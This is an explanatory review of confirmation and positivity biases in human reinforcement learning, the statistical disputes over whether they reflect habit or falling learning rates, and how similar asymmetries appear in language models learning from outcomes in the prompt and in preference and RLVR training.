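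They also use differential information to explain likelihood displacement. If an improvement can take many forms, as with general helpfulness, the target policy may need to spread its probability more widely than the reference model does, so the chosen responses can lose probability as part of learning. To test this, they compared DPO with a variant that raises the probability of chosen responses without raising that of rejected ones. The variant did worse than DPO in seven of eight comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instruction following, but better on a set of question-answering tests. Keeping the chosen response likely may therefore help when a question has one correct answer and hurt when many different responses would be good. These differences could have other causes, though, and the estimates of how widely the information was spread were noisy.

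## The asymmetry in people and the dispute over its cause

People who choose repeatedly between two options seem to learn more from outcomes that support their choice than from outcomes that count against it. Critics reply that an unbiased learner could make the same choices and appear to have the same bias. Experiments on learning from failure, which test what people remember, face a similar objection.

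### A value and two learning rates

In the usual task, a participant sees two unfamiliar symbols and picks one to try to win a point. Each symbol wins with its own probability, which the participant can learn only from the outcomes. Each pair appears many times, mixed in with other pairs. Researchers have since adapted the task for language models.

Most analyses assume that people follow a rule that Rescorla and Wagner proposed in 1972 to explain conditioning. The learner keeps a value for each option, meaning the payoff it expects, and updates it after each outcome:

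new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, and the learning rate may differ between positive and negative errors.

Suppose a win counts as 1, a miss counts as 0, and an option's value starts at 0.5. The learner has a learning rate of 0.3 for positive errors and 0.1 for negative ones. A win produces an error of +0.5 and raises the value to 0.65. A miss then produces an error of −0.65 and lowers the value to 0.585, which is still higher than at the start. With a rate of 0.2 for both kinds of error, the same outcomes would take the value to 0.6 and then to 0.48.

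A second formula turns values into choices:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−β(value of A − value of B))

The larger β is, the more reliably the learner picks the option with the higher value. If β is 5 and the other option has a value of 0.5, the uneven learner would pick the first option again about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 48 percent for the even learner. Researchers estimate β along with the two learning rates.

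### Good news about one option, bad news about the other

Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) gave this kind of task to 85 people in two experiments, with 96 choices each, and found a higher learning rate for positive errors than for negative ones. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) found the same in 20 people who made 192 choices each. They measured each person's bias as the difference between the two rates divided by their sum. The more biased half averaged 0.76, which corresponds to a positive rate about seven times the negative one. The other half averaged 0.11, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.25.

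People might learn more from positive errors because good news is pleasant, or because it suggests that they chose well. To separate these explanations, Palminteri and colleagues showed another 20 people what both options had paid. The learning rate was again higher for positive errors on the chosen option, but it was higher for negative errors on the other option. A confirmation bias can explain this pattern, but a general preference for good news can't. After a penalty for extra parameters, a model with two learning rates, one for outcomes that supported the choice and one for outcomes that opposed it, fit better than a model with four separate rates.

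The table shows one update with this bias, using rates of 0.3 and 0.1. Both options start at 0.5.

| Outcome | Option taken | Other option | Lead of the option taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both win | 0.65 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| Both miss | 0.45 | 0.35 | +0.10 |
| Only the option taken wins | 0.65 | 0.35 | +0.30 |
| Only the other option wins | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.10 |

Even when both options pay the same, the learner comes to prefer the one it took.

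Chambon and colleagues (2020) tested whether the bias depends on having made the choice. In four experiments with about a hundred people, participants chose freely on some trials and had to accept an imposed choice on others. Participants gave more weight to good news than to bad news only after free choices, according to *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a summary from the École normale supérieure in Paris. After imposed choices, they weighted the two equally. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports that the bias did not depend on whether rewards were common or rare, or on whether participants chose by pressing a button or by not pressing it.

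If people simply learned more from the rarer outcome because it is more informative, the bias should have reversed between the setting with common rewards and the one with rare rewards, but it didn't. Palminteri and colleagues also found that the bias didn't differ reliably between their pairs of options, including a pair in which each option won half the time. If the estimated learning rates are sound, the asymmetry comes from the learner rather than the feedback.

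People can still adjust to how informative the feedback is. *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards* describes an experiment that changed how informative positive and negative outcomes were by varying the volatility of each separately. Participants learned more from whichever kind was more informative.

Researchers also disagree about which direction the asymmetry usually takes. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* (2022), a review, argues that people overweight positive and confirming outcomes even in simple tasks, and draws on evidence from several species. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* reports no consensus and suggests that the model's starting value is partly responsible. Suppose a participant expects nothing at first, but the researcher's model starts the value at 0.5.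 An early win then surprises the participant more than the model implies, and an early miss doesn't surprise them. Fitting the model to the participant's choices can compensate for this mismatch by raising the positive learning rate and lowering the negative one.

### An unbiased learner with a falling learning rate

A learner that gives every outcome equal weight should change its estimate less and less as evidence builds up. Suppose it starts by treating every win probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *s* wins and *f* misses, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives an expected win probability of (s + 1) / (s + f + 2). This estimate starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after a win, and returns to 1/2 if a miss follows.

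Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality*, rewrote this calculation as a Rescorla-Wagner update. In the example, the win produces a prediction error of 1/2 and a change of 1/6, so the learning rate is 1/3. The miss produces an error of −2/3 and a change of −1/6, so the rate is 1/4. The rate after *t* outcomes is 1 / (t + 3) for both wins and misses, so it is never biased, but it falls to about 0.04 by the 24th outcome.

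Godara simulated learners of this kind and fitted the usual model, with constant rates, to their choices. The estimated rates showed a confirmation bias that the learners didn't have. The error arises because Bayesian learners rarely switch once they have built up a preference, since one more miss barely changes it. An unbiased learner with a constant rate keeps reacting to the latest outcomes and switches more often. A constant-rate model can match the Bayesian learners' low switching rate by giving more weight to outcomes that support the current choice, since this widens the gap between the two options' values.

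Godara then compared several models on the data from Palminteri and colleagues' second experiment. Lower numbers are better in both right-hand columns, and the last column includes a penalty for each adjustable parameter.

| Model | Adjustable parameters | Misfit | Misfit with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, falling rate | 1 | 9.5 | 22.1 |
| Unbiased, constant rate | 2 | 9.1 | 24.6 |
| Confirmation bias, constant rates | 3 | 6.9 | 23.3 |
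| Four separate constant rates | 5 | 6.1 | 28.2 |

The unbiased learner with a falling learning rate had the best average score after the penalty for parameters, and was the best model for most participants. But the biased models fit the choices more closely, so the ranking depends on the size of the penalty. The figures imply a penalty of about 3.2 per parameter. The standard formula gives that value for 24 choices, but each participant made 192. With so little data per comparison, even a real bias might not improve the fit enough to justify two more parameters. The scores also varied far more between participants than between models. Godara suggests that a mix of bias and falling rates may describe people better, and doesn't conclude that they are Bayesian.

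### A habit of choosing the same option again

Katahira showed in 2018 that a habit can produce the same illusion. Someone who tends to repeat their last choice, whether or not it was rewarded, will often stay with an option after a miss. A model that leaves out habits can account for this only by assigning a low learning rate to misses.

Researchers can add the habit to the model by giving each option a trace as well as a value. The trace rises when the participant picks the option and fades when they don't, and a stronger trace makes the participant more likely to pick the option again. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) applied such a model to nine experiments with 363 people. The estimated bias shrank significantly but remained in most of the experiments and in the combined data.

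Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) showed in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration* that this correction is incomplete. They fitted a model with habits but no bias to data from ten experiments, then used it to simulate participants. When they analyzed the simulated choices with a model that allows both, they found a false bias in nearly all the experiments. Part of it came from a common fitting method that assumes in advance that habits are weak, and so attributes some of the repetition to the learning rates. Without that assumption the false bias was smaller, but in one typical design eliminating it took about 7,000 choices per participant, while these tasks usually involve 200 to 400.

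Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore tested whether the bias in the real data was larger than the false bias in the simulations. The table shows how many of the ten experiments had a significant bias under each analysis.

| Analysis | Difference between the rates | Difference divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates only | 10 | 10 |
| Learning rates and habit | 6 | 8 |
| Learning rates and habit, compared with simulations | 5 | 4 |

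Even under the strictest analysis, the combined data showed a clear bias, with the two rates about 0.1 apart on average. Results varied between experiments. Palminteri and colleagues' first experiment passed on neither measure, and their second passed on both. Three of Chambon and colleagues' four experiments passed on at least one. The two experiments with the most participants, which Sugawara and Katahira ran with the same 143 people, failed on both.

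This analysis supports a real bias over habit alone, but not over Godara's alternative, because the simulated learners had constant learning rates. Vidal-Perez and colleagues list falling learning rates among the other processes that could look like a bias. The imposed choices in Chambon and colleagues' work don't settle the dispute either, since a habit of repeating one's own choices would presumably form mainly through free choices.

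Estimates for individuals are even less reliable. In *Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence*, the estimated learning rates for negative errors were very small, and fitting the model to simulated choices did not recover the rates used to generate them. Vidal-Perez and colleagues warn that studies linking unequal learning to psychiatric conditions may instead be measuring differences in habit.

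### Tests that could separate the explanations

Godara suggests testing how highly participants value an option at the end of the task. If an option wins half the time, a Bayesian learner's estimate of its value approaches 0.5. A biased learner who keeps choosing it, with learning rates of 0.3 for wins and 0.1 for losses, settles on a value of around 0.75, where the average upward and downward changes balance. Participants could then learn separately about a new option that wins 60 percent of the time and choose between the two. The Bayesian learner should prefer the new option, and the biased learner the old one. But a strong habit could also favor the old option, so the test is better at distinguishing bias from falling learning rates than from habit.

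Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a task that controls for habit. Two good options pay 2 points on average and two poor options pay 1. Within each pair, one option's payoffs vary more than the other's. Participants first choose between a good and a poor option, seeing both payoffs each time. They later choose between the two good options and between the two poor ones, without feedback.

Suppose the variable good option pays 1 or 3 and the steadier one pays 1.5 or 2.5, with equal probability. Participants mostly choose the good options during learning, so a learner with a rate of 0.3 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.1 for worse-than-expected ones would value them at about 2.5 and 2.25 and prefer the variable one. For the poor options, which participants mostly don't choose, the rates are reversed, and the learner would prefer the steadier one. Someone who simply liked risk would prefer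 the variable option in both pairs. A learner with equal rates and a habit of repeating choices should be indifferent, because the two options in each final pair have the same average and were chosen about equally often. Godara's Bayesian learner should also be indifferent, since its estimates approach the true averages. This design could answer both objections, but so far only simulations support it.

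Evidence from other tasks suggests that at least some of the asymmetry is real. In *Sympathetic involvement in time-constrained sequential foraging*, participants decided which rewards were worth the time needed to capture them. They adjusted more when a poor environment became rich than when a rich one became poor. An earlier study by Garrett and Daw found the same pattern. A habit or a falling learning rate would probably slow both adjustments, so neither obviously explains the difference.

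Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025), in *How much do we learn*, compared people's choices directly with Bayesian updating, so they did not have to assume constant learning rates. Participants acted as if they had misread 19 percent of the signals that contradicted their prior beliefs and missed 28 percent of all signals. This is evidence of confirmation bias, but it concerns signals that contradict a belief rather than disappointing rewards.

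### When uneven learning earns more

A real asymmetry wouldn't necessarily be a defect. Palminteri and colleagues cite Cazé and van der Meer (2013), who found that simulated learners with unequal rates can outperform even ones under certain reward conditions. The value at which an option settles helps explain why. If an option wins with probability *p*, and the learner has rates α₊ for positive errors and α₋ for negative ones, the average changes balance at

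value = p × α₊ / (p × α₊ + (1 − p) × α₋)

With equal rates, this is simply *p*. The table shows the gap between the settled values of two options.

| Win probabilities | Equal rates | Positive rate three times higher | Negative rate three times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

A learner can widen the gap between its value estimates for the better and worse options by learning more from wins when wins are rare and more from misses when wins are common. A fixed positivity bias would therefore help when wins are rare and hurt when they are common. The wider gap matters only if choices are noisy, because a learner that always picked the option with the higher estimate would need only a small difference.

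Lefebvre and colleagues (2022) made a similar argument for confirmation bias. In simulations where learners saw the outcomes of both options, the bias raised earnings in a wide range of settings, especially when decisions were noisy, because it exaggerates the difference between better and worse options. Suppose two options win 75 and 25 percent of the time, and the learner nearly always takes the better one. With learning rates of 0.3 for outcomes that confirm its choice and 0.1 for outcomes that don't, its estimates of the two options settle at 0.9 and 0.1. If β is 3, the learner then picks the better option 92 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent if its estimates were accurate.

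The same exaggeration can make a mistake persist. Suppose the options win 60 and 40 percent of the time, and early luck leads the learner to favor the worse one. If the learner keeps choosing it, its estimated value settles at 0.67 and the better option's at 0.33. In the previous example, where the win rates differ more, both estimates would approach 0.5, giving the learner a chance to correct the mistake.

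Bias also hurts performance when the environment changes. In Palminteri and colleagues' experiments, one pair of options swapped win probabilities halfway through. Participants with more bias made worse choices after the swap (correlations of −0.66 and −0.47 in the two experiments), although they did about as well as others on stable pairs. A strong habit would also slow the adjustment, so biased learning may not account for all of this effect.

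Chambon and colleagues reported that confirmation bias maximized simulated learners' performance in their tasks and made that performance less variable. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* reports a benefit for groups too. But Godara points out that Lefebvre and colleagues compared biased learners with unbiased ones whose learning rates never fall. A falling rate prevents needless switching, as bias does, but without distorting the learner's value estimates. If the win probabilities are stable and the learner sees both outcomes, the best strategy is to always pick the option with the higher Bayesian estimate, so bias can't improve on it. Bias therefore helps only if the learner has some limitation, such as noisy choices or a learning rate that doesn't fall.

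### Failure when both verdicts identify the answer

In Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach's two-option experiments on failure, "right" and "wrong" were equally informative if participants were guessing. If participants leaned toward the answer they gave, "wrong" was more informative because it was more surprising. Extra information in the feedback therefore can't explain why participants scored better after success.

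They could be due to consistency, as Spiller objected. Suppose participants learn a share *L* of the answers and, on the remaining questions, repeat their earlier answer with probability *c*. Their expected scores are then

- after success: L + (1 − L) × c
- after failure: L + (1 − L) × (1 − c)

Scores of 85 and 65 percent fit equal learning, with *L* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.7. But if participants guess at random whenever they haven't learned the answer, the same scores mean they learned 70 percent of the answers after success and 30 percent after failure.

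Researchers could tell these apart by asking another group the same questions twice without feedback. Consistency could account for the whole gap if people repeated 70 percent of their answers, and for none of it if they repeated only half. Much the same problem arises in the two-option reward tasks, where a tendency to repeat choices can look like weak learning from bad news.

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach argue that failure threatens people's self-image, which makes them stop paying attention. In support, they reported that participants learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes. This result also fits Spiller's explanation, because someone who only watches has no earlier answer of their own to repeat.

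Keith and colleagues (2022) replicated the poorer scores after failure and found a smaller gap when the feedback included a correction. A correction spares participants from having to infer the right answer from being told that theirs was wrong, so the smaller gap suggests that this inference causes some of the difficulty. But consistency would also produce a smaller gap if corrections helped people learn more answers overall. With *c* still at 0.7, raising *L* from 0.5 to 0.8 after both success and failure would shrink the gap from 20 points to 8.

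## Language models that learn from outcomes in the prompt

Researchers can give language models the same choice tasks they give people by describing the options and outcomes in text. A model's choices change as the record of outcomes grows, although its weights stay fixed. When researchers fit separate learning rates to these choices, they find an asymmetry like the one in people, and the same objections apply.

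### Learning without changing the weights

A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, so adding to the prompt can change its answer. Researchers call this in-context learning. The effect lasts only while the added text stays in the prompt. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't carry over to a new conversation.

In a typical task, the prompt describes casinos with two slot machines each, lists earlier results in lines such as "Machine B in Casino 4 delivered 0.5 dollars," and ends with the question of which machine to play next. The experimenter draws a reward for the machine the model chooses, adds the result to the list and sends the longer prompt back. Repeating this produces a series of choices and outcomes like a person's, from which researchers can estimate learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors. These rates summarize how choices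 respond to outcomes, but the network may not keep a running value for each machine, since the whole list is in the prompt every time it chooses.

### An early result from one model

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues gave this task to Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model (*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, 2024). Each of the 50 runs included 24 visits to each of four casinos, and every machine paid out either 25 or 75 percent of the time. The fitted learning rates averaged 0.87 for positive prediction errors and 0.10 for negative ones.

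With those rates, one win raises a machine's value from 0.5 to about 0.94, and it then takes six misses in a row to bring the value back below 0.5. A machine that wins a quarter of the time would have an average value of 0.74. One rate is nearly nine times the other, a slightly larger ratio than in the more biased half of Palminteri and colleagues' participants.

In a second task, the record also showed what the other machine would have paid. For that machine the asymmetry reversed, and the fitted rate was higher for negative errors than for positive ones. As in people, a model with one rate for outcomes that supported the choice and another for outcomes that opposed it fit better than one with four rates.

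A third task mixed the model's own visits with visits on which, according to the prompt, "someone else played". The fitted learning rates for the model's own choices were 0.35 and 0.08. For the other player's visits, a single rate fit better on average than two. Schubert and colleagues interpret this as symmetric learning when the model has no agency.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the comparison penalizes extra parameters and a single rate can win even when a second one slightly improves the fit. With 240 free choices per run, the simpler model would get a probability of about 0.94 if both fit equally well. The reported average was 0.77, which suggests that a second rate did improve the fit in some runs. The other player's visits also covered both machines equally, and their rewards didn't count toward the model's total, so wording wasn't the only difference. A cleaner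 test would take one finished record, change only "you played" to "someone else played", and compare the model's next choice under the two versions.

The 50 runs aren't equivalent to 50 people, because the model always gave its most likely answer and runs differed only in the machines' labels, their order and the randomly drawn outcomes. A narrow margin of error shows that Claude v1.3 behaved consistently, not that other models would behave the same way. Even for this model, the learning rate for positive prediction errors fell from 0.87 to 0.35 between two similar tasks.

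### Networks trained to do the task well

To test whether the asymmetry might be useful, Schubert and colleagues trained small transformer networks on these tasks. In each training episode, they drew the machines' win probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights to increase total reward. They then froze the weights and tested the networks on the tasks Claude had done. The networks earned more than either Claude or people, and their fitted rates showed the same three patterns. Schubert and colleagues concluded that asymmetric updating can be a rational response to these tasks.

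The objection about falling learning rates applies especially to this result. The best learner for such training is very close to the Bayesian learner in Godara's simulations, which also starts with every win probability equally likely. That learner is unbiased, but its learning rate falls, so it looks biased when researchers fit constant rates. Schubert and colleagues fitted constant rates to networks that they say should approximate Bayesian learning. The asymmetry may therefore come from the fitting method, in which case the result isn't evidence that biased updating is rational.

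The networks' apparent sensitivity to agency supports the same conclusion. For an ideal learner, a win is equally good evidence about a machine whoever pulled the lever. If networks that learn almost ideally still seem to treat the outcomes of their own choices differently, the fit probably reflects something other than how they weigh evidence, such as a tendency to stay with an established preference. But the networks may also have fallen short of the ideal, and Schubert and colleagues didn't fit a falling learning rate to the networks' choices.

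The same doubt applies to Claude, because a model that averaged the results listed in its prompt would also have a falling learning rate. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process could explain the pattern of fitted rates.

### Later tests and newer models

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) ran the casino task on 35 models, with ten runs each by default, and measured bias as the learning rate for positive errors minus the rate for negative errors. Of the seven well-known models it discusses in most detail, all but Google's text-bison had a very strong bias toward positive errors. This extends the finding to models such as GPT-4, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the task is the same and the fit again assumes constant learning rates.

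Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral on a wider range of tasks. In all five tasks, the record showed the outcomes of every available option. The average learning rate was 0.483 for outcomes that confirmed a choice and 0.166 for outcomes that contradicted it. Their fit allowed for a preference for whichever option the prompt listed first, but not for a habit of repeating choices. They note that unequal rates make a model repeat earlier choices, so this habit could be mistaken for unequal rates here, as happens with people.

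*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) found this kind of repetition in DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. In each condition, each model completed 200 runs of 100 choices between two planets. When both planets gave a reward a quarter of the time and sampling was least random, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3 percent of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9 percent. In at least 90 percent of those runs, the model chose the same planet at least 80 percent of the time. More random sampling made little difference, except that Gemini switched after about half its losses at the most random setting when one planet was better.

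A model that hardly reacts to losses would probably have a low fitted learning rate for negative errors. But Wang and colleagues fitted a single learning rate, between 0.09 and 0.33 depending on the condition, so they didn't test for an asymmetry. They attribute the rigidity to slow learning and nearly deterministic choice, with β at or near its upper limit of 5 in almost every condition. That explanation looks incomplete. If finding gold counts as 1, as the reported totals suggest, the fitted model at that limit would still pick an untried planet worth 0 in more than 20 percent of choices against one worth about 0.25. The actual switching rates were much lower, so the fit seems to be missing something like a habit, which Wang and colleagues suggest adding.

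*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) found that the learning models chosen for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 generally couldn't reproduce how the two had played a strategic game. The fitted parameters also barely varied between runs of the same language model, which made it hard to relate them to behavior the way researchers do with people.

Language models can also respond strongly to failure. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) used a task in which the correct responses could reverse. When the task's structure allowed inference, models got about 80 percent of the next trials right after a single failure, compared with over 90 percent for people. A failure in this task is much more informative than a loss on a slot machine, because it shows that the rule has changed. A weak response to losses in casino tasks therefore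 doesn't mean that models are generally unable to learn from losses.

Most of these casino and planet tests also make the model answer immediately. Wang and colleagues allowed only one token, and Hayes and colleagues told the models not to explain their choices. In earlier work that Hayes and colleagues cite, asking models to estimate payoffs first nearly eliminated a different bias, toward options that had paid more than the options shown with them. Reasoning before each choice might change the fitted learning rates too.

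### Optimistic forecasts are a separate matter

Psychologists use "optimism bias" to mean both learning more from good news than from bad news and expecting good outcomes. A model could overestimate a new company's chances without having seen any outcome, so an optimistic forecast isn't evidence of asymmetric learning.

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models to forecast the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail, then added the two percentages and subtracted 100. Fourteen models had positive scores, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones. A model that gives 70% for success and 45% for failure scores +15, but so does one that gives 45% for success and 70% for failure. A positive score therefore shows that the estimates add up to too much, but not which one is too high.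 The negative scores of these recent Claude models don't conflict with the learning rates fitted to Claude v1.3.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

Researchers can avoid the problems of fitted learning rates by editing the record. They keep an action the same, change only its reported outcome, and directly measure the probability that the model will repeat the action. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) uses this method on software agents, which are language models that act by writing calls to external tools. When a call fails, the surrounding program usually adds the call and its error message to the prompt and asks the model to continue.

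Gumaan tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. He made each failing call by introducing an error into a correct one, such as a renamed argument. He then measured the log-probability of the same failing call before and after the failure appeared in the prompt. It rose in all six models, by an average of 17.38 nats (natural-log units). This total covers every token in the call, and each token became about 2.8 times as likely on average.

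To separate the effect of the copied text from the effect of the verdict, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment that the program had recorded the call. The rise that remained came from having the call in the prompt, and the further change after restoring the error message came from the verdict. The last column of the table shows how often the failed call became the model's most likely continuation, which it never was before the failure.

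| Model | Total rise, in nats | From the copied text | From the verdict | Exact repeats after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 43% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 27% |

On average, the copied text accounts for 83 percent of the rise, though the parts don't quite add up to the total in two rows of the published figures. The error message should have lowered the probability of a repeat but raised it slightly, perhaps because it mentions the tool and argument again. In a second test, on repairing short programs, the message did lower the probability a little, but the copied program raised it by far more.

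Copying also made the correct call more likely, but only by 4.3 nats, because that call shares most of its tokens with the failed one. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6 to 54 percent. When the prompt instead recorded the failure of a different but similar call, the call being scored was 13.7 nats less likely than under the standard record, so most of the effect depended on the exact text of the recorded call.

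Gumaan also compared the error message with a message saying that the same call had succeeded. The call's log-probability differed by less than 3 nats in every model, and in three of the six the call was clearly more likely after the failure message. This is the closest of these experiments to a direct comparison of good and bad feedback, and it shows that whether the message reported success or failure made little difference. However, an agent has little reason to repeat a call that has already worked, which complicates the comparison.

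The models responded much more to changes in the text than to changes in its meaning. In tests with two of them, a detailed error message that named the right argument made no measurable difference, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. A second identical failure raised the log-probability by another 3.3 nats, while replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong lowered it by 13.2 nats.

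Deleting failed attempts from the prompt can make a model repeat them more often. When Qwen2.5 0.5B worked through 24 tasks on its own, 31 percent of its failed actions exactly repeated earlier failures. Deleting the failed attempts raised this share to 80 percent, because the model always gave its most likely answer and so made the same call when given the same prompt. Blocking the exact text of earlier failures reduced the share to 8 percent, but the model didn't solve any more tasks.

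These results may not hold for large models. Within each model family, the larger version had a smaller rise, mainly because it copied less. A line fitted to the six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on the figure.

Copying might also contribute to the rigid choices in casino and planet tasks, since a record of repeated visits to one option repeats that option's name in the prompt. But copying can't easily explain why Schubert and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues still found unequal fitted learning rates when the record showed both outcomes, because such a record names both machines at every visit.

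### People, prompts and gradients compared

The table compares people in choice tasks, language models that learn from a record in the prompt, and models whose weights change by gradient descent, as in reward modeling, DPO and RLVR.

| | People | Models learning in the prompt | Models trained by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good feedback | a payoff above expectation | a reported payoff or success | a judge's preference or a passed check |
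| Bad feedback | a payoff below expectation | a reported miss or error | a judge's rejection or a failed check |
| Who chose the action | usually the participant | whoever the text says did | the policy in RLVR, often another model in preference data |
| What changes | expectations about the options | later answers, while the record remains | the weights, and so responses to other prompts too |
| Where an asymmetry can enter | unequal learning rates, or habits that resemble them | copying, the wording of the record, or uneven use of outcomes | the loss, the responses' probabilities and features, or the data |

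In all three cases, whether an outcome counts as good depends on what it is compared with. Hayes and colleagues paired a machine that paid about $18 with one that paid $15, and a machine that paid $21 with one that paid $24. A learner that remembers only which machine paid more in its pair would later prefer the $18 machine to the $21 one. In four of their five tasks, the language models favored options that had been better in their original comparison more than an ideal learner would, at least when the prompt spelled out the comparisons. Preference labels provide only this kind of relative information. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that RLVR feedback often just marks an answer right or wrong. However, GRPO then compares each answer with others to the same problem.

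**Whether the learner chose the action** means something different in each case. A participant knows whether a choice was free. A prompt can attribute an action to the model that the model never took, as in Gumaan's main experiment, where he wrote the failing calls himself. The DPO loss has no term for who wrote a response, but authorship still matters indirectly because a policy usually assigns a higher probability to its own responses than to text from elsewhere.

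Asymmetries can also enter in different places when a model learns from a prompt and when it is trained. A fitted learning rate can't show whether a person or a prompted model is learning unequally or acting out of habit. In training, researchers can calculate how strongly the loss pushes on each response, but equal pushes don't guarantee equal effects. *ASymPO* (2026) rescales each answer's loss because correct and incorrect answers can have the same total weight but different probabilities under the current policy. Developers can also add an asymmetry between problems. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting* gave more weight to problems with low pass rates, which helped when a model started below 2 percent accuracy but made no meaningful difference when it started at 30 or 40 percent.

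The same failure can have opposite immediate effects in a prompt and in training. In Gumaan's experiments, putting a failed call in the prompt made small models more likely to generate it. In RLVR, a penalty lowers the probability of a failed answer because the update itself includes the sign of the feedback, so the model doesn't have to infer it from text.

### Why a chosen response isn't a positive prediction error

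The word "chosen" means different things in the two fields. In a casino task, the chosen machine is the one the learner played, while in a preference pair, the chosen response is the one a judge preferred, even though the policy may have favored the other. A finding that DPO benefits more from higher-quality chosen responses therefore does not correspond to people's tendency to learn more from outcomes that support their own choices.

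A positive prediction error also requires an outcome better than expected, and a preference label may confirm what the model predicted. Suppose a reward model gives response A a 90 percent chance of beating response B. The error is only 0.1 if the judge prefers A, but 0.9 if the judge prefers B. The Bradley-Terry loss adjusts the gap between the two scores in proportion to the error, so the label that contradicts the model has nine times the effect. The learning rate is the same for both labels. A learner with people's confirmation bias might instead use a rate of 0.3 for the confirming label and 0.1 for the contradicting one. Its adjustments would be 0.03 and 0.09, so the contradicting label would have only three times the effect.

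A preference pair produces one prediction error, which raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's. When a casino task shows the outcomes of both machines, each machine has its own prediction error, and both can do better than expected. Such cases helped Palminteri and colleagues distinguish a confirmation bias from a general preference for good news. Preference pairs can't provide them because a judge never labels both responses as winners.
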